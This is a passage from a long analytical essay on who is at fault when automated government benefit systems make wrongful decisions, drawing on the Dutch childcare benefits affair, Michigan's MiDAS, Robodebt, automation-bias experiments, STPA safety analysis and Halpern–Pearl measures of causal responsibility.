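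In PwC's view, FSV contributed to people's problems, but the root cause was the department's inconsistent way of working. PwC found dozens of routes through the process for cases that were basically alike. Staff also had no single view of a person's file, and PwC had to combine about ten systems to build one. This is a fair argument against blaming the software, but a weaker one against blaming the data. The tick in the box did harm because two offices had never agreed on what it meant.

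### Full repayment for small errors

A rival account is that the model and the labels matter much less than the law. Until October 2019 the department applied the rules on childcare benefit strictly. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, if a document was missing or a parent had not paid a small part of their share of the costs, a reviewer could treat the whole claim as unjustified. The department then stopped the benefit, reclaimed it, or both. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, read the law the same way until it changed its interpretation in October 2019.

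For example, a low-income parent might have childcare costs of €10,000 a year. The benefit covers 96%, or €9,600, and the parent owes the remaining €400 but pays only €300.

| | Costs that count | Benefit due | Amount to repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing reading | €0 | €0 | €9,600 |
| Proportional reading | €9,900 | €9,504 | €96 |

The strict reading makes the repayment a hundred times larger. The poorest parents also have to repay the most, because they receive the most. A well-paid parent whose benefit covers a third of the same costs would have to repay about €3,300 for the same mistake.

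This rule explains some of what looks like a labelling problem. A debt of €9,600 is far above the €3,000 threshold, so its size alone could lead to the intent label and the loss of the payment plan. Dienst Toeslagen suggests that the threshold may be why childcare claimants received the label so much more often than rent benefit claimants.

The rule also applied whether or not the model had selected the parent. Parents the department found through a childcare provider or because of a large claim faced the same demand.

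The statute itself is less clearly to blame. The court reached its milder reading without a change in the law, and the ministry says that in hindsight the department's approach was too strict. The department could at least cite the court's judgments from before October 2019 in its defence, whereas Robodebt's designers had legal advice against their method.

### Comparing 2,400 files

If the rival account is right, people the model selected should have fared no worse with reviewers than people the department selected in other ways. Dienst Toeslagen tested this in its December 2024 study by comparing 1,200 files the model had selected with 1,200 it had not. Half the files concerned childcare and half rent. Employees who had never handled the model's cases recorded each step the original reviewers had taken, and two outside professors supervised the work.

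For childcare, the comparison group consisted of parents whose claims the department had checked because the amounts were high.

| Childcare files | Selected by the model | Selected for a high amount |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer asked for evidence | 448 of 600 | 499 of 600 |
| Reviewer sent a reminder after a missing or incomplete reply | 71 of 221 | 14 of 197 |
| Reviewer telephoned the parent or someone else, such as the provider | 96 of 600 | 77 of 600 |
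| Reviewer marked the person for manual handling in future | 233 of 600 | 186 of 600 |
| Department added the person to FSV within a year | 17 of 600 | 24 of 600 |

People selected by the model received more reminders and telephone calls, but reviewers also marked more of them for manual handling in future. That mark seldom led to new demands for evidence. The study found no signs of harsher treatment after selection by the model. None of the 2,400 files mentioned nationality, which suggests that nationality influenced whom the department checked more than how reviewers treated them.

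The comparison for rent failed because the department had chosen people whom reviewers had flagged after an earlier check. It often had their documents already, so it asked only 12 of 600 for evidence. The study suggests using the childcare comparison for rent as well, because the model's two groups had similar results, but this is a weak substitute for a proper rent comparison.

Even the childcare result is limited. The researchers took 100 files with each type of outcome from both groups, for example 100 in which the benefit had stopped, so the study cannot show whether the model's group lost their benefits more often. The researchers also did not count intent labels in the comparison groups, although the label was among the worst consequences a parent could face. The parents in the comparison group had also come under suspicion as high-risk cases, so the study cannot rule out that being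 marked as a risk made reviewers stricter with both groups.

Treating everyone equally did not necessarily mean treating them fairly. The law required the department to send a reminder and wait for the deadline before stopping a benefit. Reviewers usually sent no reminder, and in some procedures the department sent the reminder and stopped the benefit in the same letter. The two professors warned that reviewers might have been needlessly hard on everyone.

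### Which harms each account explains

| Harm | Scores, register and labels | The law as the department applied it |
|---|---|---|
| A check that was more likely because of nationality | Explain it | Does not explain it |
| Years of manual checks after a suspicion | Explain it, through the monitoring list | Does not explain it |
| Repayment of a whole benefit over a small error | Explain, in some cases, why the department checked that parent | Explains the amount |
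| Refusal of an affordable payment plan | Explain it, through the 1x1 box and the intent label | Contributed by making debts large enough to trigger the label |

The third row combines two faults, both of which pass the but-for test. A parent who had underpaid by €100 and was selected only by the model would have kept the €9,600 for the time being if the model had not selected the application. The parent would also have kept nearly all of it under a proportional reading of the law.

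However, the data better explain who suffered, and the law better explains how much they had to repay. The department checked as many applications as its reviewers could handle, so a model without the citizenship indicator would have sent them a different group of about the same size. Under the strict rule, parents in that group who had made small mistakes would still have owed huge debts. Changing the rule would have reduced the debts of all such parents, however the department had found them.

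Some harm came from staff conduct that no score or statute required. PwC estimates that the department stopped the benefits of about 250 people on the day it entered them in the register, with no sign in the files that anyone had investigated. About 500 people sent in evidence and never received a reply, and others said they had sent documents that the department had no record of.

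## Fault of the caseworker, and whether a human check moves it

Some Dutch officials stopped benefits when no score or statute required it, but more often an official approves a result that software has prepared. People disagree about how much the official is then at fault. Some hold that whoever signs a decision, or could have stopped it, is responsible for it. Others hold that the official often had no real chance to stop the error and serves mainly to take the blame.

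### Owning the decision

Aviation law follows the first view. Software flies a modern airliner for most of its journey. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) explains that US regulations still make the pilots legally responsible throughout, and that courts have consistently upheld this.

Similar reasoning applies to casework. An official's approval gives the claimant reason to believe that a person has looked at the case. If officials are not responsible for what they approve, they have little reason to look, and the claimant may lose the only check by someone able to notice that the case is unusual. Those who hold the official responsible can accept that others are also at fault. A caseworker who approves forty demands an hour without opening a file has neglected a duty, even if the data should already have been right.

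The view is weakest when the official could not have acted differently. A caseworker may have only a single button, whereas a pilot has the training and controls to take over from the autopilot.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares an operator who takes the blame for a failure largely outside their control to a car's crumple zone, which takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology instead.

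One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed human error in a front-page headline. But the plant's managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe, and had told workers to test valves in a way that cut corners.

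The operators helped cause the accident, and Elish does not dispute this. A presidential commission thought the accident would have stayed minor without human failures. But an inquiry that looked only at the operators would have left the next shift with the same misleading instruments. Whether someone is in a moral crumple zone depends on how much control they had, so working with a computer does not in itself excuse them.

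Ben Green extends the criticism to the law in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. Second, the policies therefore legitimize faulty software and help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works and to obtain public approval.

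The second flaw depends on the first, because a rule that requires officials to check for errors is a real protection if they catch a good share of them.

### Michigan's findings with and without staff

Real cases from Michigan provide a rough test, because staff took part in some of the fraud findings that MiDAS began. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency published the final results for cases with and without staff involvement in August 2017.

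| | Decided by the computer alone | Begun by the computer, then referred to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Fraud findings reversed | 85% | 44% |

Officials had earlier spoken of roughly 28,000 cases with some staff involvement. The agency did not explain why the final number was smaller.

Findings that an investigator had handled were wrong about half as often as those the computer made alone. This is consistent with human checks reducing errors, but nobody had assigned cases to the two groups at random. MiDAS treated silence as fraud but stopped deciding automatically after some replies, so the computer-only group probably contained more people who had not replied.

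An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that, no matter who decided the case, 90% of findings were wrong when the person never replied and 40% were wrong when the person did. If nine in ten of the computer-only cases involved no reply, 85% of that group's findings would be wrong. If only 8% of the investigators' cases involved no reply, 44% of their findings would be wrong. These rates would match Michigan's even though the investigators had prevented no errors. But if investigators received the hardest cases, the comparison understates what they contributed. A controlled test would have randomly assigned similar cases to staff or to the computer.

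By May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reviewed 14,454 of the cases that involved staff and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. The reasons for the reversals are more informative about individual fault.

| Reason for reversal | Share of reversals | Who might have prevented the error |
|---|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a quarter | 72% | Whoever set the agency's practice |
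| The agency reached the claimant and learned something new | 15% | An examiner with time to make contact |
| Information arrived after the decision | 7.5% | Nobody at the time, though the agency could have reopened the case |
| There was no overpayment | 5% | An examiner who checked the calculation |
| The appeals office sent the case back | 0.5% | Unclear |

The second and fourth rows come to about 1,370 cases, or fewer than one in ten of those reviewed. An examiner might have avoided these errors while still following the agency's own practice. Most of the rest came from averaging, which both staff and software used until the US Department of Labor disallowed it. The agency reversed findings based on averaging unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often did not do, so a reversal did not prove the claimant innocent.

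### Accepting wrong advice

Experiments allow controls that Michigan's figures do not. Many test for automation bias, the tendency to trust advice because a computer produced it, even against other evidence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for it in two studies in the Netherlands, with 605 and 904 participants. They gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some participants believed an algorithm had made the prediction, and others believed a human expert had. Neither study showed automation bias.

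The second study did show selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype or an existing belief. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, and the source of the advice, algorithm or expert, made no significant difference. In a third study, of 1,345 civil servants, the researchers found neither effect. They ran it soon after the childcare benefits affair became a national scandal, and suggested that officials had become more alert to discrimination.

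*‘Just like I thought’* describes a related experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a crime prediction system. The officers followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgement, and explanations did not affect their trust. An official who agrees with a program may therefore have reached the same view without it. If so, a correct program might not have prevented the error.

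*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a much stronger effect among caseworkers who used a language model. The researchers put 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food aid to each of 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles. A control group of 31 had no help and got 49% right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had fixed these suggestions in advance so that between 53% and 100% were correct, depending on the participant.

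The suggestions raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. To isolate the effect of a wrong suggestion, the researchers compared answers to the 35 questions on which at least some participants had seen one.

| Difficulty | No suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 29.7% | 85.4% |
| Medium | 53.9% | 22.2% | 79.1% |
| Hard | 22.4% | 13.2% | 67.7% |
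| All 35 questions | 38% | 18.5% | 72.9% |

A wrong suggestion halved accuracy overall and lowered it most on the questions that caseworkers could usually answer alone. Only four of the 35 questions were this easy, so the result for those is the least certain. These caseworkers advise applicants and do not decide claims. The researchers had also asked them not to look anything up, so they had only their own knowledge to check the chatbot against. A caseworker with the policy manual and time to read it might do better.

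Wrong advice will remain common for now. The leading model on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, Claude Opus 5, correctly answers about 77% of its 459 questions about the same food aid programme. Better tools may also make the remaining errors harder to catch. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports research in which people who received direct answers relied on them more over time, and then missed even obvious mistakes.

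### Rejecting right advice

Caseworkers also turn down correct advice. Participants who received suggestions that were 96% to 100% correct scored only 76% on average. On hard questions, those who saw only correct suggestions scored 65%, even though copying every suggestion would have given them 100%. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and suspect that a lack of trust explains it.

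The caseworkers could not tell good suggestions from bad. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its real accuracy (0.04). They said they followed about 70% of the suggestions, and how often they agreed did not change significantly with quality.

If a tool is right in 80 cases out of 100, a caseworker who accepts 70% of its advice regardless of quality will accept 14 of the 20 wrong suggestions and reject 24 of the 80 right ones. Training the caseworker to be more sceptical would reduce the number of wrong suggestions accepted but increase the number of right ones rejected. Both errors would fall only if the caseworker had a better way of telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

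Some caseworkers may stop using the tool. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that caseworkers' use of a chatbot tended to decline during a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles.

Caseworkers can also improve decisions by departing from software's advice, and the best evidence for this counts against Green's pessimism. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681 in a US child protection agency. Teams of about five social workers decided which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk of a child's removal into foster care, based on past child welfare records. They did not have to consult the score or follow it.

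Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, although the teams investigated about as many families overall. The teams did not simply investigate more of the children with high scores. Notes of their discussions suggest that the score prompted them to pay more attention to things it did not cover, such as recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better with the score than the algorithm would have done alone, but their estimate relies on modelling, because the agency could not legally let the algorithm decide.

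The trial shows that people can use a score well. It did not test whether they would notice a faulty one, which Green doubts. The teams also had information the algorithm lacked and discussed each family together, advantages that a benefits caseworker may not have.

### Having no power to differ

Participants in these experiments could always choose another answer, so the results are not evidence about officials who cannot. For example, the system Australian officers used cancelled a payment as soon as they recorded a third failure, and an officer who disagreed had no way to prevent it.

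From the outside, a caseworker whose screen offers no alternative to the software's decision looks the same as one who accepts wrong advice, because in both cases a person handled the file and the wrong decision went out. Training may help a caseworker who trusts the software too much, but it does not help one who has no alternative. Spatola warns that policymakers may "confuse human presence with human judgment", and argues that a right to override the software must work in practice as well as on paper.

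### Four tests of a caseworker's fault

The name on a wrong decision shows who approved it. To show that the caseworker was a source of the error, an investigator needs evidence on whether the caseworker had access to the contrary evidence, had authority to depart from the system's output, had enough time, and recorded a reason.

Access means the caseworker could have opened the document, not just that the agency held a copy somewhere. Government Technology describes the case of Gregory Saltzman, who had failed to register for work. Michigan kept paying him for months and then accused him of fraud. At his appeal, an examiner said the records indicated a later decision on the fraud question but could not find the decision itself, and the judge called the agency's evidence laughable.

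Software that selects or summarises documents can create a similar gap. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) reports a study with a Canadian child welfare agency in which language models could not correctly identify the case notes relevant to a family's goals, especially in complex cases. A caseworker who reads only the notes the model selects may not know to look for others.

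The procedure must give the caseworker authority to depart from the software's output, and the screen must allow it. How often colleagues do so is useful evidence. If nobody has in thousands of cases, the software may be very accurate, or staff may be unable to disagree or have learned not to.

An investigator can judge whether a caseworker had enough time by comparing the minutes allowed for each file with the minutes a proper check takes. Michigan laid off hundreds of employees who had investigated fraud claims, according to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*. The remaining staff may well have been short of time, but the layoffs do not show how long any examiner had for a particular case.

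Unlike the other three points, which concern what the caseworker could have done, the recorded reason is evidence of what the caseworker did. A reason that mentions a check nobody made counts heavily against the person who wrote it. A missing reason is harder to interpret, because the system may have had nowhere to enter one. Caution is also needed if a system asks for reasons only when staff disagree with it, because approving then takes less effort than objecting and the approvals remain unexplained.

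### Ruth's caseworker

Daniel, an invented caseworker, approved the demand for £300 from Ruth. In November Ruth had uploaded her two October payslips, which showed that her 1 October pay was for work in September. Daniel could have opened them with his login but, according to the system's log, he did not. The staff manual let him hold a demand for 14 days and ask a specialist to recalculate it, and his team had done this 19 times that month. He had 60 files to finish in a seven-hour day, or seven minutes for each. Reading the payslips would have taken three minutes, but he approved the demand after one and typed "wages checked" in the box for reasons.

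All four tests identify Daniel as a source of the error. The mismatch in the tax office's data was another. Changing one fact can change this result.

| Changed fact | Test affected | Where the investigator should look |
|---|---|---|
| The payslips came by post and went into a store that Daniel could not open | Access | Whoever set up the document store |
| The screen offered only "approve" | Authority | Whoever designed the screen and the procedure |
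| Daniel had 300 files a day, or 84 seconds for each | Time | The manager who set the target |
| The system had no box for reasons | Recorded reason | The other three tests, which still point to Daniel |

The investigator should also check how Daniel's colleagues handled similar files. If nearly all of them approved demands without opening the payslips, the lapse was normal practice in that office, and disciplining Daniel would do little to help the next claimant who is paid every four weeks.

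## Fault in the whole arrangement, and how to divide it

Disciplining one caseworker does little to change a habit that the whole office shares. Some theorists conclude more generally that a wrongful decision often has no single source, and that looking for one distracts an agency from how its parts combined to cause the harm.

### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in 1980. The problem is that so many officials contribute to what a government does that often nobody can say which of them is morally responsible for the result. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), Thompson adds that this difficulty gets in the way of investigating and correcting failures.

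In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software and counted many hands as one of four barriers to accountability. The other three are that people accept bugs as inevitable, so nobody answers for them, that the computer is easy to blame, and that companies claim ownership of their software while refusing liability for the harm it does. Michigan's MiDAS is a clear example of many hands, since the agency wrote the logic trees, FAST coded them and CSG advised on the project. The Australian employment department called badly designed penalty rules a "defect", which is close to accepting bugs as inevitable. Nissenbaum thought these barriers should be removed, not used as excuses. She wanted clearer standards of care for programmers, and strict liability for software that greatly affects people's lives. Under strict liability, a producer pays for harm even if it wasn't negligent.

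### When every part works

Safety engineers argue that harm can occur even if every part does its job. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, describe how rental cars once halted ferries in Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device and the ferries both worked as intended, but the ferries' movement triggered the device and nobody could drive the cars off.

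The Mars Polar Lander had sensors in its legs to detect touchdown, so that software could shut down the engines. The sensors gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements. The software treated the signals as a touchdown and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

People still made mistakes in these examples. Someone left the false signals out of the requirements, and Leveson and Thomas blame flawed engineering of the system as a whole. The examples shift attention from the parts to the people who decided how the parts should fit together.

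That shift can change the remedy. At an Austrian university, pilots kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, although the same pedals survived in real aircraft. A real aircraft dips slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator did not show this, so pilots braked longer and harder than they needed to. Fixing the software was a better remedy than punishing the pilots, retraining them or buying stronger pedals. An agency whose caseworkers keep approving bad demands should likewise check what its screens fail to show them.

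### Systems-theoretic process analysis

Leveson's method for finding such problems, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an institution, acts on a process and receives feedback about the effect. It chooses its actions using a model of the process, meaning its assumptions about what is going on. If the model is wrong, the controller can cause harm even when it follows its instructions exactly.

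The analysis has four steps, shown here for Ruth's housing supplement.

| Step | What the analyst does | Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|
| Define the purpose | Lists the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss in the worst circumstances | Loss: a tenant cannot pay the rent. Hazard: the agency is demanding money that the tenant does not owe |
| Draw the control structure | Maps who controls what, and what feedback they receive | Policy staff control the rules, the program proposes demands, and the caseworker approves them. Payslips and appeals provide feedback |
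| Find unsafe control actions | Asks how each action could lead to a hazard | The caseworker approves a demand that counts September's work as October's |
| Explain them | Writes scenarios for why a controller might act unsafely, or why a safe action might have no effect | The program assumes that people did the work in the month they were paid |

The analyst also turns each hazard into a constraint. Here, the agency must not demand money a tenant does not owe. If it does, it must notice the error and withdraw the demand before the tenant loses the money.

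For the third step, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) lists four ways an action can be unsafe. A controller may fail to take a necessary action, as when a caseworker never asks for payslips. It may take a harmful one, such as demanding payment of a debt that does not exist. It may act too early or too late, as the Dutch benefits department did when it sent a reminder in the same letter that stopped the benefit. Or it may stop too soon or continue too long, for instance by monitoring people for years after clearing them.

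Leveson and Thomas, who helped develop STPA, report that in every comparison it found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more. But a longer list does not necessarily make it easier to predict which scenarios will happen. The method's main advantage for casework is that it makes the analyst ask about feedback. In Robodebt, for instance, the tribunal's rulings did not lead Human Services to change its rule.

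### Three mechanisms in the Dutch tax administration

*Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* (Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, 2025) applied STPA to the childcare benefits affair and found three mechanisms that safety engineers already knew from other fields.

One problem was uncoordinated control. Several divisions of the tax administration could enter and update suspicions in the same fraud register, each following its own procedure. Caseworkers could not tell who had entered a suspicion, changed it or acted on it. The divisions' procedures diverged over time, and data quality fell. In *Controlling the Point of Emergence*, a master's thesis on the same case, Enbergs (2024) traces part of the problem to ownership. The division for small and medium-sized businesses was responsible for the register, although the benefits department and others also depended on it. The debt collectors had no direct access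 and worked from lists that the register produced.

Another was a runaway feedback loop, in which a process amplifies its own effects. In the example, people on the monitoring list were checked more often, and the list also supplied training cases for the risk models. Suppose reviewers find a mistake in 10% of the files they open, however honest the claimant. If they open a person's file once, there is a 10% chance they will find a mistake. If they open it ten times, the chance of finding at least one is about 65%. The extra checks would therefore make it seem that the right people were on the list.

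"Runaway" may overstate what happened. The department sent its reviewers only as many applications as they could handle, which limited the number of checks, but the loop could still have concentrated those checks on the same people.

The third mechanism was mismatched understanding, such as when the debt collectors read a tick in the 1x1 box as proof of fraud. This is the clearest of the three because the misreading led directly to the harm. A manager could still be held responsible, since they could have written down what the tick meant.

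Enbergs's thesis concludes that it is hardly possible to single out individual groups or parties for blame. The choice of method limits the evidence for this. Enbergs used STPA, which is meant for preventing future accidents, because the aim was to design safeguards for later systems. Leveson's companion method, CAST, is meant for explaining past accidents, and Enbergs accepts that it might have revealed more about this affair.

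Enbergs also treats policy as part of the environment, because the people who design an agency's systems cannot change it. The rule that made parents repay a whole year's benefit over a small error is therefore outside the system being studied, although Enbergs recognises how much harm it did. The theory behind STPA allows a wider boundary, since it can include legislatures and courts as controllers, but an analyst who draws the boundary around one agency will find faults only in that agency.

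### Three branches of the state

The Dutch parliamentary inquiry that reported in February 2024 considered the state as a whole. Its committee of MPs held 40 public hearings, with witnesses under oath. According to the English summary of the Dutch House of Representatives' report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and justice"), all three branches of government had failed.

The cabinet drafted poor laws, and parliament passed them and left their flaws uncorrected for almost two decades. The agencies acted unlawfully and violated people's rights to privacy and equal treatment. The administrative courts knew how devastating the policy was but did not protect people from it. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was "blind to the people"* (2024) reports that the committee specifically criticised the Council of State for approving the all-or-nothing rule for years. The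 Council also advises the government on new laws, and the committee recommended moving the Council's judicial division into the ordinary judiciary.

The inquiry's explanation of why small errors ruined people is some of the best support for the "whole arrangement" view. The law made claimants responsible for the accuracy of their information, which was easy to get wrong, and both repayments and fines were high. The harm would have been smaller if errors had been rare or repayments had been low.

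Agencies also had to make cuts, and some justified their fraud work by the sums they expected to recover. The committee found that this encouraged them to look for more fraud even where there was none. The committee also blamed MPs and journalists for demanding toughness.

A committee of MPs had little to gain from criticising parliament, which makes that finding more credible. The summary does not say how much each branch contributed, so a reader could conclude that all of them were equally at fault. But it does identify a separate failure for each branch. A judge who ignores the effects of a rule neglects a different duty from an MP who votes for the rule.

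### Does shared fault excuse everyone?

Critics object that if the whole arrangement is at fault, nobody has to answer for anything. Officials have an interest in describing a failure this way. Australia's anti-corruption commission, for example, pointed to failings in the departments when it cleared Scott Morrison over Robodebt.

Supporters reply that even when many people helped cause a wrong decision, each had their own duties, and one person's fault does not shrink because more people were involved. Mark Withnell had a duty not to mislead the officials preparing the Robodebt proposal. He broke it whether or not Social Services later misled the Ombudsman, and whether or not a minister could have asked more questions. An investigator can accept that a decision had many causes and still ask what each person was required to do and whether they did it.

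Safety researchers have another reason for avoiding blame. In TU Delft's *A safe and just algorithm start with a systems perspective*, Dobbe argues that staff must be able to raise problems without fear of repercussions, and that a culture of fear and blame at the Dutch tax administration made it impossible to put the affair's victims first. This is a good argument for protecting caseworkers who report mistakes, but not officials who hide them, because an open culture is supposed to prevent concealment.

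The reply works less well if nobody broke a duty, as could happen in Ruth's case. Thompson proposes creating a duty for the future. An independent investigation would identify what individuals did and what was wrong with the structure. The government would then name specific people to monitor the structure and change it when necessary. If it failed again, these overseers could not say that it was someone else's job.

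An overseer would have helped with Australia's job-seeker penalties, where the policy team and the lawyers each relied on the other. But the overseer needs the power to stop the program, because without that power they can only take the blame.

### Two invented cases

When several people are at fault, an investigator may want to know how much each fault contributed to the wrong decision. Two invented cases show why this is difficult.

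Samira receives a demand for £900 that she does not owe. Under an unlawful rule, the agency accepts an average of her yearly wages as proof of a debt if her file contains no payslips, and it contains none. The caseworker does not ask for them, although Samira would have sent them the same day. A lawful rule, payslips on file or a telephone call from the caseworker would each have prevented the demand, so all three faults pass the but-for test. The test does not show which mattered most.

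Owen never sees a notice about his benefit. For security, the agency puts the notice in his online account and posts him a code to unlock it. The code goes to an old address, and the account no longer works. He needed both the code and the account to read the notice, so correcting either fault alone would not have helped, and neither passes the but-for test.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed an account of causation that deals with both cases. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, explains it. The investigator first writes down the facts as variables, and then an equation for how each depends on the others. If 1 means that a fault or a bad result is present and 0 means that it is absent, the two cases become:

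- Samira's debt = min(bad rule, missing payslips, no question asked)
- Owen's missed notice = max(old address, dead account)

The minimum is 1 only if all three faults are present. The maximum is 1 if either fault is.

A fault then counts as a cause if it meets three conditions:

1. The fault and the result both happened.
2. There is some setting of the other variables in which removing the fault removes the result. With the fault in place, the result must still follow in that setting, even if the investigator returns any of the other facts to what they really were.
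3. The proposed cause contains nothing unnecessary. "The old address and the colour of the envelope" does not qualify.

To test whether Owen's old address was a cause, suppose that his account had worked. He would still have missed the notice if it had gone to the old address, but he would have read it if it had gone to the right one. So the old address is a cause, and the same reasoning shows that the dead account is one too.

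The NESS test also counts both as causes. Halpern objects that NESS does not define when a set of conditions is "sufficient", which matters if one cause overtakes another. Suppose a program seizes a claimant's tax refund at 2 a.m., and at 9 a.m. a caseworker orders the same seizure and finds nothing left. The program took the money, but it fails the but-for test because the caseworker would have taken the money later. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, the program is a cause and the caseworker's order is not, because the order seized nothing. The definition gives this result only if the investigator includes a variable for which seizure took effect, so the investigator needs to know when each was attempted.

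### Degrees of responsibility

So far every cause counts equally. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern give each cause a degree of responsibility of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the result depended on this cause alone. Anything that is not a cause gets 0.

They use an election as an example. If a candidate wins 6–5, any one of the six supporters could have reversed the result, so each has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five supporters would have to switch before any remaining supporter could reverse the result.

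| Cause | Other changes needed (N) | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Each winning vote in a 6–5 election | 0 | 1 |
| Each of the three faults behind Samira's debt | 0 | 1 |
| Each of the two faults behind Owen's missed notice | 1 | 1/2 |
| Each vote in an 11–0 election | 5 | 1/6 |

The degrees are not percentages. Samira's add up to 3, so a court could not use them directly to divide £900 of compensation among those at fault.

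The degrees also depend on how the agency designed its process. If Owen's letter and his online account had each contained the full notice, he would have missed it only because both failed. Repairing either would have been enough, so each fault would have a degree of 1. An investigator who knows that the address was old and the account dead, but not whether Owen needed both to get the full notice, cannot calculate the degrees.

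A low degree does not make a repair less urgent. The agency could have prevented Samira's debt by correcting any one of three faults, each with a degree of 1. To get the notice to Owen, it would have had to correct both faults in his case, each with a degree of only 1/2. A third fault that would also have blocked his notice would lower all of them to 1/3. An agency could thus lower the degree of every fault by adding more faults of this kind, which is the old objection about shared fault expressed in numbers.

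Halpern admits that the definition is "naive" and suggests alternatives, such as halving the degree for each extra change or giving some variables more weight. Halving would leave Owen's two faults at 1/2 each but put three such faults at 1/4 each. Halpern cites some experimental evidence that people judge responsibility in roughly this way. Later work he cites suggests that they also consider how many different changes would make a cause decisive.

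### What the numbers leave out

The formula does not identify whose job it was to prevent the result. Halpern describes a hospital with 100 doctors in which a patient stays ill because nobody treats him. Any of them could have treated him, so if the model includes them all, they are all causes. Halpern solves this by adding information about what is normal, including that doctors treat the patients assigned to them, so that only the assigned doctor counts. This is sensible, but it requires the investigator to settle who had the duty before calculating anything. The formula gives Samira's missing payslips a degree of 1 even if the agency had told her she could throw them away.

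Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge with a second calculation, the degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility that a person should have expected, given what they believed before acting. Suppose Samira's caseworker thought that only one in twenty such debts was false. Not asking would have a degree of responsibility of 1 if the debt was false and 0 otherwise, so the degree of blame is 0.05. If the caseworker had read an audit showing that 60% were false, the degree of blame would be 0.6. A caseworker who ignored the audit might have believed the lower figure but should have known the higher one. Halpern notes that legal theories differ on whether to judge people by what they knew, what they should have known or what they learned afterwards, and the formula works with any of these.

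Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives open to a person. Their formula also omits the effort prevention takes. If asking for payslips takes five minutes and the agency handles 12,000 such cases a year, asking every time takes 1,000 hours a year. Rewriting the rule might take 200 hours once. Either measure would have spared Samira, and the formula gives the two omissions the same score.

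An investigator can combine the causal analysis with these other facts. Suppose the inquiry into Samira's debt found the following.

| Cause | Degree | Duty | Knowledge | Cost of prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad rule | 1 | The head of policy had to check the rule against the statute | Had legal advice that averages were not proof | 200 hours once |
| Missing payslips | 1 | Samira had to keep payslips for six months, and the agency asked about wages from two years before | Did not know she would need them | Small, had she known |
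| No question asked | 1 | The guide required the caseworker to ask if the file was empty | Knew it was empty, but not that the rule was unlawful | Five minutes for this case |

Samira is a cause of her own debt but did nothing wrong. The caseworker neglected a simple duty in one case. The head of policy neglected a more important duty despite a warning, and could have protected every claimant for a fifth of one year's cost of asking them all for payslips. The head of policy is therefore more at fault than the caseworker, although both have a degree of responsibility of 1.

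## Which records tell one fault from another

An investigator comparing Samira's caseworker with the head of policy had to know what each had read before acting. Agencies often cannot supply this information. The Dutch benefits department cannot reconstruct its model's selections, and nobody took minutes at several meetings where Australian officials discussed Robodebt. Researchers have proposed ways to keep better records. Their proposals overlap, but each focuses on a different part of the process.

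### What the main proposals would keep

Provenance is the recorded origin and history of a piece of data or a decision. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) propose using it for decisions that depend on data from several organisations, and compare it to tracking goods through a supply chain. An agency would record who supplied each piece of data, how its systems processed it, what staff did and who received the result. An investigator could then trace a wrong demand back to the organisation or program where the fault began, and examine that part closely.

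An agency can capture this information in two ways. With disclosed provenance, programmers specify what each application records, so anything they did not think of is missing. With observed provenance, the operating system or other infrastructure records every data flow. This misses less but produces far more material, and it cannot capture what an employee was thinking. Singh and colleagues expect most organisations to need a combination, with some entries written by hand.

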